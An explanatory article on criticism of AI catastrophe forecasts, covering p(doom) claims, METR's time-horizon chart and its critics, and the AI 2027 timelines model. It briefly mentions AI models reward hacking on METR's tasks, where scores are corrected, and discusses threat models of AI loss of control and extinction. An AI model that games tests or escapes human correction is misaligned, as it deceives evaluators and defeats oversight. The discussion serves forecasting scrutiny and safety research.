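# The criticism that AI catastrophe forecasts rest on charts and scenarios rather than evidence

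## The criticism and the parts of a catastrophic-risk forecast

A catastrophic-risk forecast is a claim about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death, or about when it will do so. Such forecasts come from staff at AI companies, independent research groups, academics and bloggers, who support them with charts of AI progress, computer models, written scenarios, expert surveys and theoretical argument. Critics argue that this supporting material makes speculation look like science.

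Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this criticism in November 2026, while teaching a graduate seminar on forecasting. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) wrote that movements that expect the end of the world are old, but that computers have given them a new tool, "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations." Recht compares AI forecasts to the population scare of the 1970s. Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in that decade, and *The Limits to Growth* then used a computer simulation, World3, to put charts and numbers behind similar fears. Recht sees the same argument in forecasts about AI: a quantity grows exponentially, and if the growth continues, everyone dies.

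Recht also argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a story about the coming years by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, are "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on what engineers and executives say they intend to build. This is in tension with his earlier charge, since a forecast's early milestones become more believable if companies with trillions of dollars are working towards them. Recht also argues by analogy throughout, and does not examine an AI model to identify which input is wrong.

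### Hubinger's ten per cent

The argument had reached a mass audience two months earlier through a single probability estimate. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.) "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote in a post reprinted in Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

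The Bahraini news site GDN Online reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried instead about AI that might soon improve itself. Retellings often left out both qualifications. Hubinger did not explain how extinction would happen.

Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Many readers suspected a sales pitch because Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked and that some of it could be "PR and marketing". Lennard (2026) argued in the Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that such talk lets executives avoid addressing the damage their products already do. Others took the number seriously.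 The British politician Darren Jones cited it in a letter calling for a multinational treaty, according to the radio station Gaydio. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called it "not unreasonable" on the BBC. The science writer Ball, who recounts that interview in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks that arguing over the percentage concedes too much because the industry has set the terms of the debate.

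A company can profit from a true warning, so its motive does not show whether its risk estimate is accurate. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but still thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. Their inside knowledge is a reason to listen, but outsiders cannot check it.

Readers need to know the event and the deadline to judge a forecast, but much of the dispute also mixed claims about different events and dates. Coxon's deadline was about 2030, and Hubinger's was about 2036. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" within a few years. In response, Benthall (2026) asked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* what outcomes are similarly bad.

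### Four complaints

Critics tend to make several complaints in one breath. They are separate, and a forecast can survive one of them and fail another.

One objection is that the measurements are poor. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity running from animals through people to superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, answers that the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and predicting political events, so "more intelligent" describes something real. The exchange appears in Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026).

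Recht compares AI forecasts to World3 to argue that an extrapolation can be arbitrary even when the measurements behind it are sound. Alexander accepts that AI progress will level off eventually, but replies that nobody has a compelling argument for placing the ceiling at any particular point, including human level. That is a good answer to a sceptic who is sure progress will stop soon, but it doesn't establish when anything will happen.

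The complaint that people mistake a story for evidence is about the last part of the forecast, in which people die. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile motive plus superintelligence would wipe out the whole species. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who was a doubter until recently, answers that the stock objections have well-established rejoinders, which doubters must then address. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, also points to a paper in which Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman try to classify the ways AI might kill everyone, with example scenarios for each class. Gowers is still too uncertain to urge any position on readers. The classification addresses the complaint that nobody has described how extinction could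 happen, but it doesn't establish how likely any of the routes is.

Last, critics say that forecasters invent the probability. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls it "a hunch with a percent sign" and cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in support. Axios relays the defence that, inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The two sides are closer than they sound, since the software engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, agrees that such numbers help people compare and revise their beliefs. Gold objects to publishing them, because journalists who hear "10%" from an alignment lead assume that an expert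 has estimated something.

Whether p(doom) is a hunch is a separate question from whether the chart of AI task lengths by the research group METR is sound. Even if the chart were flawless, Hubinger's 10% would still not be a measurement.

### The chain from trend to catastrophe

Most forecasts of disaster share the same five linked steps, even when only the final number reaches the public. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) summarises one example, the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update. The group expects a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that can match the abilities of an AI company's employees, in 2027. Such a system could then improve itself, and the danger follows from that.

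| Link | What the forecaster has to claim | What usually supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured trend | AI ability is growing at a known rate | Trend data from tests of AI systems |
| Date of automated AI research | By a given year AI can do the work of an AI company's researchers | Trend data extended by a model; surveys about dates |
| Takeoff | AI then goes from automating research to far exceeding human ability | Models of how research speeds up; theory |
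| Loss of control | People can no longer correct or stop the systems | Theory; experiments on present models; scenarios |
| Catastrophe | The systems kill people on a vast scale or disempower them for good | Theory; scenarios; surveys about extinction |

Measured evidence is concentrated near the top of the table. Trend data bear directly on the first link and, when combined with a model, on the second. Scenarios cover all five links, but as a story, and a vivid ending adds no support for the earlier links. Survey respondents often give only a date or a final probability, so their answers do not show which links they doubt.

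The chain also helps distinguish critics who seem to agree. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport questions the takeoff step. He doubts that agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can become superintelligent on their own. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually but disputes the step from there to annihilation. Evidence that AI research is speeding up should therefore weaken Newport's objection considerably but barely affect Marcus's.

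Some feared catastrophes don't require every step in the chain. If terrorists used AI to design a biological weapon, for example, they could cause a catastrophe without anyone losing control of the AI. A person's p(doom) may or may not include such attacks.

### Timing, conditional risk and total probability

Forecasters make three kinds of claim about this chain. A timing forecast gives a date for a milestone, such as a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but no probability of disaster. A conditional risk is the chance of disaster if powerful AI arrives. A total probability is the chance of disaster by a deadline, taking into account the chance that powerful AI does not arrive by then. Hubinger's figure is a total probability.

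Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment at OpenAI and joined its board that September, made two of these claims in one week. In a post that Axios quoted, he said that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it". This claim is conditional, so someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away could accept it without alarm. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he also saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", a claim that includes a timeframe.

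Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems, simple multiplication connects the three:

P(catastrophe by 2036) = P(powerful AI by 2036) × P(catastrophe by 2036, given powerful AI by then)

Two hypothetical forecasters, Anna and Ben, both put the total risk of AI catastrophe at 10%, but they disagree about both factors behind it. Anna gives powerful AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2036 and catastrophe a 12.5% chance if it does. Ben gives 20% and 50%. If new trend data persuaded Ben to adopt Anna's estimate for timing, his total would rise to 40%, while hers would stay at 10%. A p(doom) figure alone hides both the disagreement and the effect of new evidence, which is a practical reason to ask for the factors.

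Totals are also hard to compare when they cover different events. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a figure of "maybe 20%" within a year, which Wennerberg quotes. It covers any outcome in which misaligned AI stops the reader living normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. Extinction is a small part of that, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's, which is half as large and covers ten times as long.

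### Growth and uncertainty in one example

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Suppose an AI system can today complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. It reaches 4 hours after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three. On an ordinary chart, the curve looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, the same numbers form a straight line, which makes the steady rate easy to see. It also makes later increases look smaller than they are, since the step from 32 hours to 64 takes up no more room than the step from one hour to two.

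Suppose a forecaster believes that AI can automate research once it completes tasks of 160 hours, roughly a working month. Going from 1 hour to 160 takes about 7.3 doublings, so at six months each the date is 44 months away. But the forecaster is unsure of the doubling time. Their median guess is six months, and they give an 80% chance that it is between four and nine. The median forecast is then 44 months, with an 80% interval of 29 to 66 months. Forecasters often call such a range a confidence interval, but here the 80% expresses the forecaster's degree of belief and doesn't come from a statistical procedure.

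Because the forecast assumes exponential growth, it is much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the task length that research requires. If research requires tasks of 1,600 hours, ten times the original assumption, the median date moves back by only 20 months. If the task length is unchanged but the doubling time is nine months instead of six, the date moves back by 22 months. The range from 29 to 66 months accounts only for uncertainty in the doubling time. If performance on long tasks turns out to be a poor guide to research ability, the true date could fall far outside that range.

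### Four questions about grounding

Both sides claim to be "evidence-based", so the term is too loose to settle much here. A link in the chain has empirical grounding to the extent that the answers to four questions are yes.

1. Are the inputs measured? In the example, a forecaster could estimate the doubling time by testing successive AI systems. The 160-hour threshold is a judgement, however many decimal places the model prints.

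2. Does the model reproduce data it was not fitted to? A modeller with enough adjustable settings can make a curve pass through any set of past points. A better test is to hide the latest year of data, fit the model to the rest and compare, or to run a backcast, which means running the model backwards to see whether it gives the known past.

3. Have earlier forecasts by the same method come true? Misses count as well as hits, and so does the link they belong to. Recht (2026), in *The Reverent in the Right*, complains that people treat a prediction that "comes true" as proof of a forecaster's special powers. An accurate call about coding ability is a real success, and it says very little about extinction.

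4. Does the evidence bear on the link in question? Results on software tasks are evidence about software tasks. Getting from there to loss of control takes further premises, and each needs support of its own.

Shendruk contrasts p(doom) with tomorrow's chance of rain, which rests on physics and centuries of records, and with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on more than a hundred years of safety data. The rain and plane-crash forecasts do well on all four questions. For human extinction, the answer to the question about past forecasts can never be yes, because nobody would be left to record that a forecast was right. This limit also applies to low estimates, since neither a person who puts the risk at 0.1% nor one who puts it at 10% can base the number on past AI extinctions.

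## What METR's time-horizon chart measures

Many forecasts about AI start from a chart by METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. METR tests AI systems on software tasks and plots the length of task each system can manage against its release date. The AI Futures Project extends the trend to estimate when superhuman coders will arrive. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include Senator Bernie Sanders and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

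The vertical axis shows each AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length means the time a human takes to do the task.

### From tasks to a trend line

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, for example, takes about an hour. The other seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that each take an expert about eight hours. A program scores every answer.

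METR then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them doing the tasks, with the same instructions the AI systems got. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. METR had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated how long those would take.

Next, each AI system attempts each task several times, with tools for writing and running code. METR's staff check suspicious runs and correct the scores if they find reward hacking, which is getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended.

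METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each system's results. With lengths counted in doublings, it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. METR fits h and β to the system's successes and failures.

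Finally, METR plots each system's horizon, h, on a logarithmic scale against its release date and draws a straight line through the leading systems. The slope of that line gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating any system's horizon. The method therefore does not build in the exponential growth found in the data.

Suppose an invented system has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6. The formula gives these success rates:

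| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

At 80% success the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below 4 hours, or about 50 minutes. It would be true to advertise this system as handling four-hour tasks and also true to criticize it as unreliable on anything over an hour. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real systems, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

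The same curve would put the 99% horizon at little more than a minute, but that figure is too unreliable to use. In a January 2026 note published by METR on the method's limits, one of the paper's main contributors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score 99%, so every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

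The smooth curve also doesn't show how much a system's performance varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of about that length, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How the doubling time has changed

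When METR first published the chart in March 2025, it reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A revised version of the paper puts the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Its data run from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with 110 minutes. The o3 result was above the trend line, an early hint that horizons were growing faster than before.

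METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released that January, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 systems. The doubling time depends heavily on where the line begins:

| Systems included | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 line in version 1.1 uses the old estimates for the earliest systems. A forecaster can quote "METR's doubling time" as three months or as more than six, depending on the period chosen. To judge such a forecast, readers need to know which period it uses and why.

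Both columns show that progress has sped up, but some of the difference between them comes from the change in tasks. With the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper, although none of those systems had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

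Estimates for individual systems have become much less certain as the systems have improved. Under version 1.1, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it estimated at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55.

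METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The summary also says that the original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the version 1.1 figure for systems since 2023.

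### Where the task suite runs out

To measure a 20-hour horizon, METR needs many tasks of about 20 hours that the system sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In version 1.1, only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and people had timed just five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best systems passed almost everything in it. METR now warns on its measurements page that figures above 16 hours are unreliable, which is why the Mythos Preview estimate is a minimum.

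The Mythos Preview interval, from 8.5 to 55 hours, affects a forecast less than its width suggests. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower, or about 2.7 doublings. At a doubling time of 105 days, which lies between the two recent figures in version 1.1, that is 283 days of progress, or roughly nine months. A forecaster who starts from 16 hours would have to make the forecast about three months later if the true horizon were 8.5 hours, and about six months earlier if it were 55.

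Adding longer tasks lets METR measure longer horizons, but equal steps on the chart may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 systems and estimated how hard each task is for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. They found that it does rise steadily over most of the range, but barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold steps and take up the same height on the chart. Tasks lasting weeks may not follow the earlier pattern either. If difficulty levels off again at those lengths, horizons will grow quickly with little real improvement in AI, and if it steepens, they will appear to stall.

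### How people misread the chart

According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reports that people often misinterpret the chart because its measures are complicated. METR lists several of these mistakes. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI works on its own for four hours, since it usually finishes several times faster than a person. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because anyone could split them up. The human in the comparison resembles a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks the background knowledge of someone already working on the project.

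The most important mistake for forecasting is to treat a time horizon measured on software tasks as if it applied to all work. The research group Epoch AI argues that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of task. It cites Tamay Besiroglu, who worked out roughly what the method would have shown for chess. Computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and anyone who took chess as a guide to work in general would have expected automation decades too early. On simple computer chores, AI systems did worse than their software horizons would suggest. In 2025, when the leading systems could do hour-long programming tasks about half the time, the best score on a set of chores that took people a median of 112 seconds was just over 40%.

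METR accepts the point. Its follow-up study found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Horizons also grew exponentially in other fields, which gives some support for applying the trend more widely. But in some kinds of work, how long a task takes people hardly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and its models' success on them, and according to METR's note, its author still doesn't know why.

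Even within software, a horizon doesn't measure how much work a company can hand over to AI. Some jobs are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or higher. If a system needs help half as often but fails in more complicated ways, each failure takes longer to fix. That's why METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation.

### Witkin's case against the chart

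In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin goes much further and concludes that the chart "cannot be saved". METR did not comment before the article appeared, but its publications address most of his points.

Witkin first objects that the tasks are contrived. A program marks the answers, no other people or AI agents are involved, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and the environment doesn't change on its own while the system works. He took this list from METR's paper. METR also rated the tasks of a minute or longer on 16 kinds of "messiness". On the messier half, no system in the plot he reproduces succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

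Kwa and colleagues reply that models score lower on messier tasks but improve just as fast. On tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messy and the tidy halves. This is a good answer for the tasks METR had, but none of them scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR tried work of that sort in its November 2026 update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Witkin's doubt about realism is therefore strongest for research tasks, which are the ones that matter most when the chart is used to forecast automated research.

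He is harsher about the human timings. METR kept 286 successful attempts at the HCAST tasks, about three per task, from people it found mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so a slow worker earned more. METR offered bonuses for speed, but the largest went only to the fastest person on each task. According to the paper, contractors could instead earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task. Both could be true of different people. Quitting makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because METR discards failed attempts, while working slowly makes them look longer.

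Witkin's best evidence that the timings are inflated comes from an appendix to METR's paper. When METR gave outside contractors real problems from its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. METR acknowledges on its measurements page that its timings probably overstate how long an expert would need. The 5-to-18 range comes from only four problems, so it shows that familiarity with the code matters a great deal but gives only a rough idea of how much.

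The systems may also have seen the answers. By Witkin's count, about a third of the HCAST tasks in the chart have public solutions that could have entered the training data, and almost two thirds carry some risk of this kind. METR partly checked for this by running three models on those same private problems, which they could not have seen. The models' results roughly matched what the contractors' times would predict. The check was small, and all three models are now old.

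### Level and slope

The usual defence of the chart is that errors like these don't change the trend. If every timing is twice too long, every horizon is too. The whole line on a logarithmic chart then sits one doubling too high, but its slope stays the same. An error in level moves a forecast much less than an error in slope. Extrapolating from OpenAI's o1, Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving its horizon would delay the forecast date for month-long tasks by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

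Several of the complaints concern the level of the trend line rather than its slope. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the horizons by a factor of about five but barely changes the doubling time, which falls from 207 days to 204. Hiring faster contractors would lower the line without changing its slope if they were faster by the same proportion on every task. The messiness results, though limited, also suggest a difference in level.

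In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human task times affect METR's results. METR treats these times as exact when it calculates its intervals, and Witkin argues that proper intervals would be enormous. When ErnestScribbler added the missing uncertainty, the intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3. None of these changes shifted the doubling time by more than 10%.

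Witkin replies that the errors vary by task. An expert might save little time on a short task and a lot on a long one. If so, METR has overstated the length of the long tasks most, and the true line is flatter.

If METR's timings were right for 15-minute tasks but too long by a factor of two for 4-hour tasks and a factor of four for 64-hour tasks, every four doublings on the chart would be only three in reality. A measured doubling time of 105 days would really be 140, and a system charted at 16 hours would have a true horizon of 5.7 hours. On the charted trend, AI would go from 16-hour tasks to month-long tasks (167 hours) in about 12 months. Correcting for timings that were all twice too long would raise that to 15 months. Correcting for the growing bias would raise it to 22, and the gap would be wider for longer tasks. A growing bias can therefore shift the forecast more than the whole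 Mythos Preview interval does, and METR's intervals would not reveal it.

METR's paper contains an example of an error that varies with task length. Its researchers repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems with estimated rather than measured completion times. Horizons appeared to double every 70 days, about twice as fast as the 143 days on METR's own tasks for systems of the same year, probably because the estimates for easy problems were too low. The analysis assumed that problems in the quickest category took 3.9 minutes, but METR's contractors needed an average of 33 minutes on the four they tried. The estimates for harder problems were about right.

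Witkin is right that the slope could be wrong, but he has much less evidence that it is wrong in the direction he suggests. He cites METR's finding that contractors spent between 25% and 75% of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. But such overhead inflates the measured length of short tasks the most, which would make real progress since 2023 faster than the chart shows. The four problems from METR's own code suggest the same pattern, where contractors were 14 to 19 times slower on the five-minute problems and about 5.5 times slower on the twenty-minute one. Discarding failed attempts also makes the chart understate progress, because people fail most often on long tasks.

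None of this settles how accurate METR's timings are for the longest tasks, most of which are estimates. In its note, METR relays a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague, that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the measured speed-up in progress in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data cannot confirm or rule out. Timing more people on tasks longer than eight hours would do more to settle the argument than adding more AI systems to the chart.

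### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second chart shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of AI ability. It doesn't use human timings. The index relies on item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. A model gains more from passing a test that most others fail, and a test counts as hard if only strong models pass it. Models that have taken different tests can be placed on the same scale as long as enough of the tests overlap.

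This means arguments about contractors and hourly pay don't affect the index, and Epoch AI can add harder tests when old ones become too easy. The drawback is that a score of 150 shows only that a system did better than one that scored 140, while a time horizon of four hours gives a reader some idea of what a system can do.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. A fixed number of points a year can describe the same progress as METR's fixed doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated ability scores from METR's data without converting them into human time, and after rescaling, the scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons on their logarithmic axis.

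Some measures besides METR's chart also show faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, which lean towards programming and mathematics, but none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models tackle without outside tools. Companies have concentrated reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, on programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be weaker for work that is harder to check. It also notes that the WeirdML data go back only about a year before the first "reasoning" models, so the analysis could have missed a modest speed-up there.

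Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone can measure acceleration in AI ability. No scale of AI ability has steps of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so a change in slope may reflect the scale instead of the systems. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is an example, and there is no better reason to think the index has equal steps. This objection weakens claims such as "AI is improving twice as fast" more than it weakens a forecast that AI will pass a particular set of tasks by a particular date, which people can check by running the tasks.

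## Extending the curve in the AI 2027 timelines model

METR's measurements cover only existing systems, so a forecaster has to decide how the curve continues. The best-known attempt is part of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in which a fictional company has a superhuman coder by March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain the reasoning behind that date in *Timelines Forecast*. They define a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers.

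The AI 2027 timelines forecast uses two models. The time-horizon model extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need to handle. The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, and adds the time needed to overcome each remaining obstacle. Both models draw uncertain inputs at random from ranges, calculate a date, and repeat this thousands of times to produce a spread of dates. Eli Lifland's median was August 2027 on the time-horizon model and December 2028 on the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which he trusted more. His overall forecast, which also allowed for factors outside the models, was 2030.

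The scenario therefore runs faster than its authors expected. In November 2025 they added a note to it explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

### An exponential and a superexponential curve

The time-horizon model starts from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Their estimate was a compromise between METR's figure of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and the doubling time of about three and a half months since 2024.

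If the doubling time stays the same, growth is exponential. Write H0 for the starting horizon, T0 for the doubling time and t for the months since the start:

H = H0 × 2^(t/T0)

Lifland gave this curve a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the remaining 10% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% longer. The write-up described the superexponential rule only in words. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, worked out the equation in a long critique of the model published in June 2025.

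Call the reduction α, so that here α is 0.1. The opening doubling takes T0, the next takes (1 − α) × T0, the one after that (1 − α)² × T0, and so on. Adding these up as a geometric series gives the time that n doublings take:

t = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

Solving for n, and putting the answer into H = H0 × 2^n, gives the curve:

H = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With the model's central inputs, the two curves look like this:

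| Months from the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 42 | 161 hours | 14 million hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year, the curves are too close to distinguish using METR's measurements. After three years, AI can do tasks that take a person a week and a half on one curve, and five working years on the other. Anyone choosing between the curves in 2025 had to rely mostly on argument.

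The choice of curve also determines how much the other inputs matter. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 working years, while Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough, an 80-fold difference. On the exponential curve, AI reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73, a gap of 28 months. On the superexponential curve, it reaches them after 29 and 37 months, a gap of only eight.

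### Infinity after 45 months

The superexponential curve becomes infinite when the expression in brackets reaches zero, at t = T0/α. If T0 is 4.5 months and α is 0.1, that is 45 months, or roughly the start of 2029. The starting horizon H0 does not appear in this formula.

A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes almost 36 doublings. On the superexponential curve alone, AI would take 44 months to reach the 15-minute horizon it actually had in 2025, and its horizon would become infinite within the one remaining month.

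The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended the forecast overall, agreed that this shows something wrong. He suggested in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (Mowshowitz, 2025) that the superexponential effect should not begin until AI can do tasks lasting at least minutes. The modellers Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) replied later that year in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They argue that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because in their view the ease of each doubling depends on how capable AI already is. With that adjustment, the curve that starts from 15 nanoseconds reaches infinity after about 163 years.

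This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, since nobody who believed in the curve would have started it there with a 4.5-month doubling time. But the formula is unchanged, and the date of infinity still depends entirely on the doubling time and α. With a 4.5-month doubling time, the curve reaches infinity after 90 months if α is 5% and after 30 months if it is 15%. Lifland and Jurkovic had put a range on the doubling time but fixed α at 10% without explaining why, which titotal thought was the strangest choice in the model. Lifland had in fact given α a range in a revision dated May 2025, which moved his median by one month. That small shift doesn't make α unimportant, because a range that extends in both directions can leave the median almost unchanged while making very early and very late dates more likely.

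### Why growth might speed up

Titotal's larger complaint was that the write-up gave hardly any reason to believe in this curve. One of its arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal pointed out that this makes recent progress look faster than it was, so correcting for it weakens the case for the curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo withdrew the argument.

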